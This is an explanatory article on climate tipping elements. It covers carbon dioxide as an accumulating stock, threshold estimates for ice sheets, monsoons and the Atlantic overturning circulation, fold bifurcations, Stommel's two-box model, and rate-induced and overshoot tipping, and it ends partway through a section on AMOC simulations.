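# Climate tipping elements: thresholds inside a hazard that accumulates

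## Stock hazards, threshold hazards and tipping elements

Climate tipping elements are large parts of the climate system, including ice sheets, ocean currents and possibly monsoons, that may pass into a different state once warming reaches a critical level. Most of that warming comes from carbon dioxide, whose effect builds up with each tonne people emit. Tipping elements therefore involve both a stock hazard, which grows steadily worse, and a threshold hazard, which does little harm until the threshold is crossed and then does a great deal. People usually handle these two kinds of hazard differently.

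The harm from a *stock hazard* depends on an accumulated amount, and each addition makes it somewhat worse. Smoking, for example, damages the lungs over decades. No single cigarette matters much, and much of the damage remains after the smoker quits. The harm from a *flow hazard* depends on the current rate of an activity. Traffic noise, for example, disturbs a street only while the traffic runs. A *threshold hazard* does little harm below a critical level and great harm above it. A river can rise for days behind a levee without flooding the town, but once the water reaches the top, a few more centimetres are enough to flood it.

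People can often wait to act on a flow hazard, because the harm ends when the activity does. With a stock hazard, slowing the activity only makes the harm grow more slowly, and by the time the harm is obvious, much of it has already been incurred. With a threshold hazard, the distance to the threshold matters most, and nobody may know what it is.

### Carbon dioxide as a stock

Carbon dioxide counts as a stock because natural processes remove it so slowly. In *The state of greenhouse gases*, Tarasova, Lan and colleagues (2026) give removal times ranging from years, for exchange with the surface ocean, to hundreds of thousands of years, for the weathering of rock. The deep ocean also takes up heat slowly, and they conclude that carbon dioxide affects the climate indefinitely once it reaches the air. Methane, the second most important of the long-lived greenhouse gases that people emit, is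 closer to a flow. Chemical reactions in the atmosphere destroy it, and its lifetime is about nine years. Assuming simple exponential decay, about 4 per cent of a methane release remains after thirty years. Constant methane emissions therefore lead eventually to a constant concentration, whereas constant carbon dioxide emissions at anything like today's rate keep the concentration rising.

The global average concentration of carbon dioxide reached 426.8 parts per million in 2025, 153 per cent of its 1750 level, according to *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026), an announcement by the United Nations weather agency, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) gives 425.6 parts per million, based on data from a United States monitoring network. The paper is an annual update of the main figures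 of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and closely follows the IPCC's methods. It estimates that carbon dioxide accounts for about two thirds of the heating effect of the long-lived greenhouse gases.

Peak warming from carbon dioxide is nearly proportional to the total people have ever emitted, almost regardless of when they emitted it. This is partly because two effects roughly cancel after emissions stop. The ocean keeps absorbing carbon, which lowers the atmospheric concentration and would cool the surface. But it also absorbs less and less heat as it warms toward equilibrium with the air above, which would warm the surface. As a result, the temperature stays roughly where it was.

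For the size of the effect, Forster and colleagues use a median of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide:

warming ≈ 0.45°C × (tonnes emitted ÷ 1,000 billion)

The world now emits about 42 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. Ten years at that rate add 420 billion tonnes, which at 0.45°C per trillion tonnes causes 0.19°C of warming. If emissions fell by half tomorrow, the next decade would still add about 0.09°C, and only emissions near zero would stop the rise. Human-induced warming is increasing by 0.27°C per decade, rather than 0.19°C, because other greenhouse gases add to it and cleaner air contains fewer particles that reflect sunlight.

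Proportionality also lets researchers calculate a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before reaching a given level of warming. Forster and colleagues estimate that, from the start of 2026, the budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C is 130 billion tonnes, a little over three years of present emissions. For 2°C, it is 1,050 billion tonnes for an even chance and 600 billion for a 90 per cent chance. The difference between the two 2°C figures reflects only the uncertainty in how strongly temperature responds to each tonne. Removing a small amount of carbon dioxide from the air should lower the temperature about as much as emitting it raised it, but in some model studies this symmetry weakens when the removal is large.

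Human-induced warming reached 1.37°C above the 1850–1900 average in 2025, with a likely range of 1.1 to 1.7°C. Single years can be warmer or cooler than this. WMO's *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning to phrase* (2026) reports about 1.47°C for the first nine months of 2026, a year with a very strong El Niño, the recurring natural warming of the tropical Pacific. Estimates of tipping thresholds refer to sustained warming, so 1.37°C is the better figure to compare with them.

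### Tipping points and tipping elements

Timothy Lenton and colleagues set the standard vocabulary in *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system* (2008). They defined a tipping point as a critical threshold where a very small disturbance can "qualitatively alter the state or development of a system", and a tipping element as a component of the Earth system, at least roughly 1,000 kilometres across, that human actions this century could push past such a point. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) defines a tipping point as a "critical threshold beyond which a system reorganizes ...".

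The most widely used list of tipping elements since then is in *Updated assessment suggests >1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022). The paper counts a system as a tipping element only if change beyond the threshold sustains itself. This usually happens through a self-reinforcing feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change, but the feedback has to be strong enough. Suppose that one unit of ice loss causes enough extra warmth to melt a further half unit, which leads to a quarter, and so on. The total loss is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 units, so the feedback doubles the original loss and then stops. The process continues without any further push only when each round produces at least as much change as the round before, and most self-reinforcing feedbacks in the climate never reach that condition.

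Abruptness and irreversibility are separate properties. Greenland's ice sheet would melt slowly, over at least a thousand years and more probably ten thousand, but it would not regrow if the temperature fell back only to the threshold for its loss. Armstrong McKay and colleagues put that threshold at about 1.5°C of warming, whereas past climates and models indicate that ice spreads over the whole island again only below about 0.3 to 0.5°C. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. Arctic sea ice can disappear within decades, but most of it would grow back in a colder climate.

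Armstrong McKay and colleagues point out that the IPCC applied a stricter test than its written "and/or", which would seem to include both cases. It ruled out Greenland because the loss is not abrupt and Arctic sea ice because the loss is not irreversible. "Abrupt" also has two meanings in this literature. Some researchers use it for a change faster than its cause, while the IPCC reserves it for one that takes a few decades or less and then persists for at least as long. Under the IPCC's meaning, a sudden change in the forcing (the outside influence that pushes the system) could produce an abrupt change without a tipping point.

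### Estimated thresholds

The four systems that matter most here are the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the monsoons, and the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), which carries warm water north near the surface and returns cold water south at depth. The table's 2022 figures for the AMOC and the West African monsoon come from *Tipping Elements*, a summary of the 2022 assessment by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). The later figures come from Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2025), in *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks*, the scientific part of the Global Tipping Points Report 2025, a large collective review published by the University of Exeter.

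| System | Threshold in 2022 (range) | Timescale in 2022 (range) | Position in 2025 | Confidence in 2025 that it can tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMOC | 4°C (1.4–8°C) | 50 years (15–300) | No single temperature; the threshold depends on the path of warming | Medium |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3°C) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) | Range now 0.8–3.4°C | High |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1–3°C) | 2,000 years (500–13,000) | 0.5°C proposed as a precautionary limit | High |
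| West African monsoon | 2.8°C (2–3.5°C) | 50 years (10–500) | No new figure | Low |
| Indian, South American and East Asian monsoons | None | None | None | Uncertain |

The first temperature in each row is the warming at which the system would probably tip, and the range covers the levels at which it might tip. Present warming is above the low end of the range for both ice sheets and just below it for the AMOC.

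In the last column, Abrams and colleagues rate their confidence that a system can tip on a plausible future path within the coming centuries to millennia, not how likely it is to tip or how well its threshold is known. High confidence requires several independent kinds of evidence that agree, including strong parallels in past climates and consistent behaviour across simple and complex models. Low confidence means that there is only one line of evidence, or that tipping appears only in particular models. Greenland can therefore have the top rating even though its threshold is uncertain by 2.6 degrees.

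Since 2022, the threshold estimates for the two ice sheets have moved in opposite directions. Greenland's upper limit rose after a modelling study found nearly complete melting only at 3.2 to 3.4°C. Abrams and colleagues now consider West Antarctica's lower limit too high to be a safe long-term level. West Antarctica's estimate had already fallen before then. According to Armstrong McKay and colleagues, the 2008 list put the threshold at 3.5 to 5.5°C, and by 2022 the estimate had dropped by more than half. It is therefore only a rough guide, whatever its confidence rating.

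Temperature may be the wrong measure of the AMOC's threshold. Fresh water from melting ice can weaken the circulation by making the surface water lighter, and the speed of warming seems to matter as well as the amount. The 4°C in the table is best read as a placeholder in the middle of a very wide range.

Of the entries with a numerical threshold, the West African monsoon has the weakest support. Tipping would bring more rain and a greener Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, so it would not be straightforwardly harmful. According to PIK, it is not entirely clear that tipping would happen at all. The 2022 assessment included the monsoon because it changed abruptly in the past, models fail to reproduce those changes, and the consequences of tipping would be enormous for the region. The scale of the consequences is a good reason to study the monsoon, but it is not evidence that a threshold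 exists.

### Systems outside the list

Several well-known parts of the climate system do not count as tipping elements in these assessments. Abrams and colleagues exclude Arctic summer sea ice with high confidence, El Niño and the large-scale clouds and circulation of the tropics with medium confidence, and the jet stream (the band of strong winds that steers weather in the middle latitudes) with low confidence. Permafrost (permanently frozen ground) and mountain glaciers may tip region by region, but the review finds no single global threshold for either. PIK's summary lists gradual permafrost thaw and the weakening of land and ocean carbon sinks as self-perpetuating processes with no threshold, or only local ones.

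A change can be harmful without being a tipping element. Arctic summer sea ice has shrunk rapidly since the 1970s, and Armstrong McKay and colleagues describe the decline as a linear response to cumulative emissions. Darker open water absorbs more sunlight and speeds the melting, but other processes release heat and limit this feedback. Each additional tonne of emissions causes a little more ice loss, much as expected of a stock hazard.

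The list of tipping elements keeps changing. Lenton and colleagues named nine candidates in 2008, including Arctic summer sea ice, El Niño and the Indian monsoon. Later assessments dropped summer sea ice and El Niño and marked the monsoon as uncertain. Arctic *winter* sea ice was classed as a tipping element in the 2022 assessment, as probably not one in the Global Tipping Points Report of 2023, and as uncertain in 2025. Some of these changes reflect new evidence, and others reflect different definitions.

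For the systems that stay on the list, both the stock and the distance to the threshold can be expressed in tonnes of carbon dioxide. If Greenland's threshold lies at 1.5°C, it is 0.13°C above present warming. Counting carbon dioxide alone, that is about 290 billion tonnes, or seven years of emissions at today's rate. If the threshold lies at 3.4°C, the distance is about 4,500 billion tonnes, or more than a century of emissions. If it lies at 0.8°C, the world has already passed it, and what matters is how far above it the temperature stays and for how long. The University of Exeter's *Governance of Earth system tipping points* (2025), the policy part of the same report, treats tipping processes as fundamentally different from climate change as people currently understand it, but the same emissions drive both. If a stock can trigger a threshold, is it still useful to sort hazards into these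 two kinds?

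## The theory of how slow build-up causes sudden change

A stock that rises smoothly can make a system jump if the system has both a self-reinforcing feedback and a stabilizing one. The stabilizing feedback grows faster than the disturbance, so it eventually stops the change. Both kinds affect the Earth's temperature. A warmer planet has less ice, so it reflects less sunlight and warms further, but it also radiates more heat to space, roughly in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature.

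### A worked example

One of the simplest equations with both feedbacks is

dx/dt = 0.5 − S + x − x³

Here S is the stock, x is the condition of the system (for example, the strength of an ocean current measured from some midpoint), and dx/dt is the speed at which x changes. A larger stock pushes x down. The term +x is the self-reinforcing feedback, which pushes x away from zero. The term −x³ is the stabilizing feedback, which pushes it back. The stabilizing feedback is the weaker of the two near zero (0.125 against 0.5 at x = 0.5) and the stronger further out (8 against 2 at x = 2). The constant 0.5 only sets the values of S at which the system's behavior changes. The numbers have no units and do not describe any real current or ice sheet.

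The system rests where dx/dt is zero. At S = 0.5 this requires x³ = x, which has three solutions: 1, 0 and −1. If x rises from 1 to 1.1, dx/dt is −0.23 and x falls back. If x drops to 0.9, dx/dt is +0.17 and x rises again. The state at 1 is therefore stable, as is the one at −1, but the state at 0 is unstable. A system placed exactly at 0 would stay there, but from 0.1 it climbs to 1 and from −0.1 it sinks to −1. The unstable state is like the top of a hill between two valleys, and nobody would observe the system resting there. It marks how far a disturbance can push the system from one stable state before it ends up in the other.

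| Stock S | Upper stable state | Unstable state | Lower stable state | Recovery time in the upper state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.19 | None | None | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.34 | −1.13 | 1.2 |
| 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.52 | −1.15 | 5.3 |
| 0.89 | None | None | −1.16 | None |

The first 0.5 units of stock lower the upper state by 0.19, the next 0.3 lower it by 0.21, and the next 0.08 lower it by 0.16. Up to this point, the system looks like a stock hazard in which each added unit does more harm than the last. The next 0.01 lowers the system's state by 1.79, because the upper state and the unstable state, which had been moving toward each other, met at x = 0.58 when S reached 0.885 and vanished. Mathematicians call this a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. Past it, only the lower state remains.

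The recovery time in the last column is the time a small disturbance takes to shrink to about a third of its size. It equals 1/(3x² − 1) and grows without limit as the fold approaches. This growth is the basis of the early-warning signals that researchers look for in climate records. The same expression gives the drop in x per unit of added stock, so an extra 0.001 of stock lowers x by 0.0003 at S = 0 and by 0.0053 at S = 0.88.

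Suppose the stock now falls again. At S = 0.88 the upper state exists once more, but the system is at −1.15, on the far side of the unstable state, so it stays in the lower valley. It is still there at 0.8 and at 0.5. The system jumps back up only when S drops below 0.115, where the lower state meets the unstable one and vanishes. Undoing a change that came at 0.885 therefore means removing 87 per cent of the stock. This is hysteresis, as with Greenland's ice, and here it applies anywhere between 0.115 and 0.885.

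Whether x jumps suddenly depends on the strength of the self-reinforcing feedback, which is a if the feedback term is written as ax instead of x. When a is zero or negative, there is only one state for each value of S, and x declines without a jump however large the stock becomes. When a is positive, two stable states exist over a range of S that is 0.77 × a^1.5 wide. At a = 1 this range runs from 0.115 to 0.885, a width of 0.77. At a = 0.5 the width is 0.27, so a feedback half as strong leaves about a third of the hysteresis. A modest error in estimating a feedback can therefore cause a large error in locating a threshold, or a wrong conclusion about whether one exists.

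### Stommel's two-box ocean

The American oceanographer Henry Stommel worked out the first physical case in *Thermohaline Convection with Two Stable Regimes of Flow* (1961). He described two stirred vessels of water joined by a thin tube at the bottom and an overflow at the top. One vessel exchanges heat and salt through porous walls with a warm, salty reservoir, and the other with a cold, fresh one. In later readings of the model, the warm vessel stands for the tropical Atlantic and the cold one for the far north.

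Warmth makes the water in the first vessel lighter, but salt makes it heavier, so temperature and salinity drive the flow in opposite directions. Let T be the temperature contrast between the vessels and C the salt contrast, each scaled so that it would reach 1 in still water. Let f be the flow through the tube, negative when water runs along the bottom from the cold vessel to the warm one. With some letters changed, Stommel's equations are

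dT/dt = 1 − T − |f|T

dC/dt = δ(1 − C) − |f|C

λf = RC − T

In the first two lines, the walls drive each contrast toward 1, and the flow reduces it by mixing. The mixing does not depend on the direction of the flow, so the lines use the absolute value |f|. The number δ is the speed of salt exchange relative to heat exchange, λ is the resistance of the tube, and R is the effect of salt on density relative to that of temperature when both contrasts are at full size.

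Stommel set R = 2, δ = 1/6 and λ = 1/5 and read three steady flows off a graph, at about −1.1, −0.30 and +0.23 (a numerical solution gives −1.07, −0.31 and +0.22). Only the middle one is unstable. At −1.1, temperature dominates and cold water flows quickly along the bottom toward the warm vessel, much as the AMOC carries cold water south at depth. At +0.23, salt dominates and the flow is slower and runs the other way.

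Both feedbacks come from changes in the flow. If the temperature-driven flow weakens, water spends longer in each vessel, so the salt and temperature contrasts both grow. The larger salt contrast weakens the flow further, while the larger temperature contrast strengthens it. Because salt exchange is six times slower than heat exchange, the temperature contrast is already close to its limit when the salt contrast can still grow a lot. Below a certain flow rate, the salt effect therefore outweighs the temperature effect.

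Adding fresh water at the cold end increases the salt contrast, which raises R. With Stommel's other two values unchanged, the temperature-driven flow continues until R reaches about 2.33. The flow then reverses, and the original circulation returns only when R falls below 1. Stommel described the same kind of hysteresis for the tube's resistance. A slight increase could make the circulation jump to the salt-driven state, where it would stay even after the resistance returned to its old value.

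The model can even be reduced to one equation much like the worked example. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, use a version in which temperature adjusts so fast that it counts as constant, leaving

dy/dt = F − y[1 + 6.2(1 − y)²]

where y is a rescaled salt contrast and F is the supply of fresh water. This is again a cubic. It has two stable states when F lies between about 0.96 and 1.30.

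Oceanographers were slow to take up Stommel's 1961 paper, which Marotzke counts among the seminal works of the field in *Stommel’s 1961 Tellus Paper on Thermohaline Circulation Stability* (2026). Stommel mainly wanted to explain why the North Atlantic and enclosed seas such as the Mediterranean have such different layering, according to *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (2019), so his paper was hardly a forecast for the Atlantic. The model's flow law is also a weak point because it makes the current proportional to the density difference, which is right for a thin tube but not necessarily for an ocean basin. Reducing the real circulation to one density contrast requires assumptions about how density and flow vary across the whole basin, as *Basin-Scale Nonlinear Dynamics of Thermohaline Ocean Circulation. Part I* (2026) explains. More complete ocean models have nevertheless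 reproduced the qualitative result, according to *An eddifying Stommel model* (2017). The two-box model shows that ordinary physics can produce two stable circulations, but it cannot show how close the Atlantic is to switching between them.

### Three routes to tipping

Stommel thought a jump might follow either from a disturbance to the water under constant conditions or from a slight change in the conditions. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) calls the first noise-induced tipping and the second bifurcation-induced tipping, and adds a third kind, rate-induced tipping. Ashwin and colleagues found all three in a one-equation model of the Earth's average temperature, each under different settings.

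In the worked example, bifurcation-induced tipping happens at S = 0.885. When the forcing crosses a critical level, however slowly, the state the system was in ceases to exist and the system moves to another. In this kind of tipping, the size of the stock determines the outcome if it stays above that level, but it does not determine the timing. Once the system has tipped, bringing the stock back to just below the level does not reverse the outcome.

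Noise-induced tipping can happen without any change in the stock. Weather, volcanic eruptions and other irregular disturbances can push the system past the unstable state, either through one large disturbance or an unlucky run of small ones. In the worked example, the push needed falls from 1.0 at S = 0.5 to 0.45 at S = 0.8 and 0.11 at S = 0.88. The stock therefore determines the probability of tipping, but two identical systems with the same stock can end in different states. As an early application, Ashwin and colleagues cite work on a simple climate model in which random disturbances moved the planet between a warm and a cold state about every 100,000 years. This matches the average spacing of the ice ages but does not explain their regularity.

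In rate-induced tipping the forcing may never reach a critical level, or no critical level may exist. The system tips because its stable state moves faster than it can follow. The worked example cannot do this below S = 0.885. Its upper state always lies above 0.58 and its unstable state always below, so a system that lags behind on the upper side never finds itself on the wrong side of the hill. Rate-induced tipping needs a hill that moves past the place where the system used to rest. Ashwin and colleagues give a minimal case:

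dx/dt = (x + L)² − m

where L is the forcing, rising at a steady rate r, and m is a positive constant. For any fixed L there is a stable state at −L − √m and an unstable one at −L + √m. As L rises, both slide downward together and always stay the same distance apart. No value of L is dangerous in itself. To see whether the system can keep up, measure its position relative to the moving states by writing y = x + L, which gives

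dy/dt = y² − m + r

A steady position must satisfy y² = m − r, so one exists only if r is no greater than m. With m = 1 and r = 0.5, the system follows its stable state indefinitely, trailing it by 0.29. With r = 1.1, no steady position exists, and the system runs away if the rise goes on long enough.

Their temperature model behaves the same way. They changed the settings that link ice and reflected sunlight at different speeds, but always through the same values from start to finish. At a speed parameter of 0.18 per year, the temperature left its stable state and then returned, but at 0.19 per year it never returned.

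For this third route, the stock alone does not determine the outcome, because two paths to the same total can end in different states. The speed at which a stock rises is itself a flow, so annual emissions could matter to a tipping element even though peak warming depends almost entirely on the cumulative total. Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin (2021), in *Rate-Induced Tipping*, list the release of carbon from peat soils, the response of coastal wetlands to rising seas and the Atlantic circulation among the systems where critical rates may apply. Modellers have tested the Atlantic circulation by raising carbon dioxide at different speeds. Wieczorek and colleagues also warn that a system can tip even when the forcing changes more slowly than the system recovers, if a small change in the forcing moves the stable state a long way. Rate-induced tipping is not always permanent, since some systems move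 far from their stable state and then return to it.

Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, offer a practical test. If an instant jump in the forcing to its future level would leave the system on the wrong side of the unstable state, some speed of change will tip it. They argue that the rate of change matters even more than the level under present conditions, because people are changing the forcing so quickly. That claim is a judgement about the world and does not follow from the mathematics. The theory proves that critical rates can exist, but finding one for a real ice sheet or ocean current takes measurements and detailed models.

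### Why a brief overshoot can be harmless

When the stock crosses a critical level, the system changes slowly at first. In the worked example, if S steps from 0.88 to 0.89, x takes about 25 time units to fall from 0.63 to zero, about fifty times the recovery time at S = 0.5. The system barely moves near x = 0.58 because the two feedbacks and the push from the stock almost cancel there. If S returns to 0.8 during this slow phase, the unstable state is at x = 0.34. The system climbs back to 0.79 if x is still above that value, but continues down to −1.13 if x has already fallen below it.

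Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how much overshoot a system can survive. Let R now stand for the greatest distance by which the forcing exceeds the critical level, and t for the time it spends above that level. The system avoids tipping if

d × R × t² ≤ 16

The constant d is a property of the system. Just below the critical level, it equals the square of the recovery rate divided by the remaining distance to that level. The recovery rate is one divided by the recovery time. A system that recovers quickly also tips quickly, so if d is large, only a small or brief overshoot is safe. For the worked example, d is about 6.9, and the condition becomes R × t² ≤ 2.3. Quadrupling the overshoot from 0.01 to 0.04 halves the safe time from about 15 time units to about 7.6.

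Ritchie and colleagues use a simplified model of the Indian monsoon in which the forcing is the fraction of sunlight that the region reflects. The critical fraction in the model is 0.53. The modelled monsoon survives an overshoot of 0.005 for about 30 years and one of 0.02 for about 15 years, close to what the formula predicts. They present these numbers as an illustration, not a guide for policy.

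The formula assumes that the forcing rises and falls slowly along a smooth arch and that the overshoot is small. For larger overshoots, *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) finds that the safe time shrinks faster. Doubling a small overshoot cuts the safe time by about 30 per cent, while doubling a large one can cut it by up to half. Random disturbances make the boundary between safe and unsafe overshoots probabilistic, and they can tip a system even if the forcing turns back just short of the critical level.

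The theory implies that slow climate systems can survive a longer overshoot of their thresholds than fast ones. In their 2021 paper on temperature overshoots, Ritchie and colleagues set the AMOC's threshold at 4°C and compared two warming paths that both end at 1.5°C. The first exceeded the threshold by 1°C and took about 3,500 years to settle. The modelled flow fell from 9 to 2 million cubic metres per second and stayed weak. The second exceeded the threshold by 2°C but settled within 1,150 years, and the flow recovered. In their ice-cap model, which has a threshold of 2°C, the ice survived a 3°C peak if temperatures came down to 1.5°C within 400 years. The modelled monsoon and Amazon rainforest could survive an overshoot for decades at most, and sometimes only years. In these models, the fast systems therefore limit the peak temperature, and the slow ones limit the final temperature.

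These results depend on assumed thresholds, taken from the middle of published ranges, and on models with only one or two variables. The contrast between slow and fast systems is more reliable than any of the dates. In these models, bringing warming back to the threshold is also not enough for recovery. The AMOC recovered only after warming had dropped some way below 4°C, where the unstable state lies at a weaker circulation, so the weakened AMOC was again above it and could recover.

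In theory, overshooting a temperature threshold can be safe if the overshoot is short, but accumulated carbon dioxide tends to make it long. Ending emissions does not bring the temperature down, so one degree of cooling requires removing about 2,200 billion tonnes of the gas from the air, equal to more than fifty years of present emissions.

A system that avoided tipping while the forcing was high can still tip if the forcing then falls faster than the system can follow. The 2023 review by Ritchie and colleagues calls this "return tipping". Overshoots may also come from other tipping elements. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) extended the inverse-square law to a slow system that acts on a faster one, using simple models of Greenland with the AMOC and of the AMOC with the Amazon. As the slow system tips, it can temporarily push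 the fast one past its critical level. The fast system can still avoid tipping, depending on the strength of the link and on how much slower the first system is.

### Whether a single critical level exists

The account so far assumes that the system has two stable states and leaves the first at a single critical level. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) gives several reasons why large parts of the climate may not fit this description.

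A tipping element may have more than two stable states. In a box model that divides the northern Atlantic into an eastern and a western part, uneven warming and fresh water can stop the sinking of water in one part while it continues in the other. This partial collapse has a different critical level from a full collapse. Greenland's south is closer to melting than its north but receives far more snow. Ice-sheet simulations have found four alternative stable states for Greenland, including some in which only the northern or only the southern ice has gone. Antarctica would probably also lose its ice in steps, with different regions tipping at different levels of warming. A single threshold temperature for such a system is therefore ambiguous unless it is tied to a particular step.

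Greenhouse gas concentrations are changing at least as fast as most parts of the climate can respond, except possibly the atmosphere. The deep ocean and the ice sheets therefore lag well behind the state they would reach if the forcing stopped changing. Whether a lagging system tips depends on its past path as well as on the current level of forcing. This also affects simulations, which modellers usually start from a settled state because simulating the long history before it would take too much computing time. The level of forcing at which the model tips can then depend on how far that starting state is from the one the real history would have produced.

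In the worked example, a single number separates the starting points that lead to one state from those that lead to the other. In a chaotic system, the boundary can be so finely folded that nearly identical starting points lie on opposite sides. In several climate models, runs that began almost alike have ended in different states. For such a system, even knowing the stock and its history to within a small error would give only a probability of tipping. Lohmann notes that a system can stay near the boundary for a long and unpredictable time, which hides the danger but leaves a period in which reducing the forcing might still return it to its original state.

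Much of this comes from simplified models, and Lohmann does not claim that the real climate has all these extra states. Some may be artefacts of coarse models, and small-scale turbulence may merge others, which would leave a few large thresholds. Alternatively, the states may be so numerous and close together that the change looks continuous. The system would then lose a little with each addition to the stock, as Arctic summer sea ice does, although each small loss might still be hard to reverse.

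## Simulations of the Atlantic overturning circulation

Stommel's two vessels show that an ocean current can have two stable states. Researchers use climate models to find out whether the AMOC also has two, and what would move it from one to the other. These models divide the ocean and atmosphere into thousands of cells and calculate how water, heat and salt pass between them.

### How the circulation works

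The AMOC carries warm, salty water north, and the water becomes denser as it loses heat to the air. In late winter, when the surface water around Greenland and Iceland is densest, it mixes with the water below, in places to a depth of about 1,000 metres. This mixing, called deep convection, occurs mainly in the Labrador and Irminger Seas, on either side of Greenland's southern tip, and in the Nordic Seas further north.

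Convection and sinking happen in different places. Most of the sinking takes place in currents along the edges of the basin, and convection supplies those currents with dense water. Between 1,000 and 2,000 metres down, water is denser on the western side of the Atlantic than on the eastern side, and the resulting pressure difference keeps the deep current flowing south. Much of the deep water returns to the surface in the Southern Ocean, where strong westerly winds draw it up.

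Oceanographers measure the flow in sverdrups (Sv), or millions of cubic metres per second. All the world's rivers together carry a little more than one sverdrup. In the climate models that Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues (2025) examined in *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse*, the AMOC carried between 14 and 26 Sv in the late twentieth century.

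### How it could shut down

Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026), in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, describe how the circulation shuts down in current models. The shutdown begins when warmer air takes less heat from the sea in winter, so the surface water stays lighter and mixes less deeply. Over the convection sites, the change in heat exchange is at least ten times as important as the change in freshwater supply, even with meltwater from Greenland included.

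When convection weakens, a smaller volume of dense water reaches the deep western edge of the Atlantic. The dense water already there takes about 50 years to dissipate, so the deep current keeps flowing for decades after its supply has stopped. In the models, convection collapses within 20 to 30 years, while the deep circulation takes 50 to 100 years to shut down.

As the current weakens, it carries less salt to the far north, which weakens it further. This is the feedback in Stommel's vessels, now called the salt-advection feedback. The current also carries less heat north, which partly offsets the feedback, as in Stommel's model.

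A second feedback acts within the water column. The northern seas receive more fresh water from rain and snow than they lose by evaporation. Convection normally mixes this fresh water downward and brings saltier water up. When convection weakens, fresh water collects at the surface, making the surface layer lighter and the next winter's mixing even harder.

The atmosphere compensates for the weaker ocean current by carrying more heat north, which further reduces the ocean's heat loss. Sea ice eventually expands and leaves salt in the water as it freezes. The added salt would help convection restart, but in the models this effect comes too late and is too weak to prevent the collapse. The deep circulation shuts down only if convection stops at every site, and it usually stops last in the Nordic Seas.

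Drijfhout and colleagues examined two models closely and found that in both, warming started the decline and the loss of salt then caused most of it. Experiments that only add fresh water to the ocean therefore test the salt feedback but leave out the warming that usually starts the decline.

### Adding fresh water slowly

In such experiments, which modellers call hosing, they add the water so slowly that the ocean stays close to equilibrium, so any sudden change must come from the ocean's own feedbacks. René van Westen, Michael Kliphuis and Henk Dijkstra published the best-known recent case in 2024, using the Community Earth System Model (CESM), a widely used American climate model, with greenhouse gases held at their pre-industrial level. The water went into the Atlantic between 20 and 50 degrees north, and the model removed an equal amount elsewhere to keep the ocean's average salinity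 constant (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026, *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*). The circulation collapsed when the added flow reached about 0.5 Sv, after some 1,700 model years. Later runs held the flow at 0.18 or 0.45 Sv for 500 years, and each value supported both a strong and a collapsed circulation.

The experiment reproduces Stommel's result in a model with a full atmosphere, sea ice and realistic coastlines. Dijkstra's 2026 review, *Multi-Stability of the Present-Day Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, concludes that the present AMOC has a second stable state and that the evidence for it has broadened.

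The size of the threshold is much less informative. At 0.5 Sv, it is about 65 times the present melt rate of the Greenland ice sheet, but this ratio is a poor measure of the margin of safety because part of the 0.5 Sv only makes up for the model's own errors. Errors in the Atlantic salt balance make the model's circulation too stable, and without added water this version of CESM has only one stable state under pre-industrial conditions. The threshold also depends on where the modellers add the water and how they compensate for it. Anastasia Romanou, who refereed the 2026 paper, points out in its *Peer Review File* (2026) that the AMOC collapses in other models with much less fresh water, sometimes without any Greenland melt at all. Most importantly, the experiment leaves out warming, which normally starts the chain of events.

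### Raising carbon dioxide at different speeds

Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra tested the effect of warming directly in a study published in *Nature Climate Change* in August 2026. They started from CESM's strong circulation with a constant 0.45 Sv of added fresh water, then raised carbon dioxide from 285 to about 1,160 parts per million (ppm), four times the pre-industrial level, at three speeds. They compared these runs with earlier ones that followed standard scenarios for greenhouse gases and airborne particles up to 2100 and then held the concentrations fixed until 2500.

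| Path of carbon dioxide or emissions scenario | Added fresh water | Outcome | Warming when the collapse began |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 ppm a year for 1,750 years | 0.45 Sv | Survives to the end, at 5.5°C | None |
| +2.5 ppm a year for 350 years | 0.45 Sv | Collapses | 2.0°C |
| +5 ppm a year for 175 years | 0.45 Sv | Collapses | 2.0°C |
| Low emissions | 0.45 Sv | Weakens, then recovers | None |
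| Intermediate emissions | 0.45 Sv | Collapses | 2.2°C |
| Intermediate emissions | 0.18 Sv | Recovers | None |
| High emissions | 0.45 Sv | Collapses | 2.8°C |

The observed CO2 concentration rose by an average of 2.6 ppm a year between 2015 and 2025, slightly faster than in the middle ramp. The slow ramp does not resemble any likely future. Börner explains in ECO Magazine's *Rate of climate change affects stability of the AMOC* that the team chose a rate far below today's to separate the effect of speed from that of temperature.

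The last column gives the warming at which the collapse began, while the current was still flowing. Van Westen and colleagues date the beginning from the exchange of heat and fresh water between the air and the northern Atlantic. This exchange normally makes the surface water denser on balance, and they count the collapse as under way once it makes the water lighter. In the runs that collapse, this change happens about a century before the flow falls below 5 Sv.

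#### Why slow warming is safer in this model

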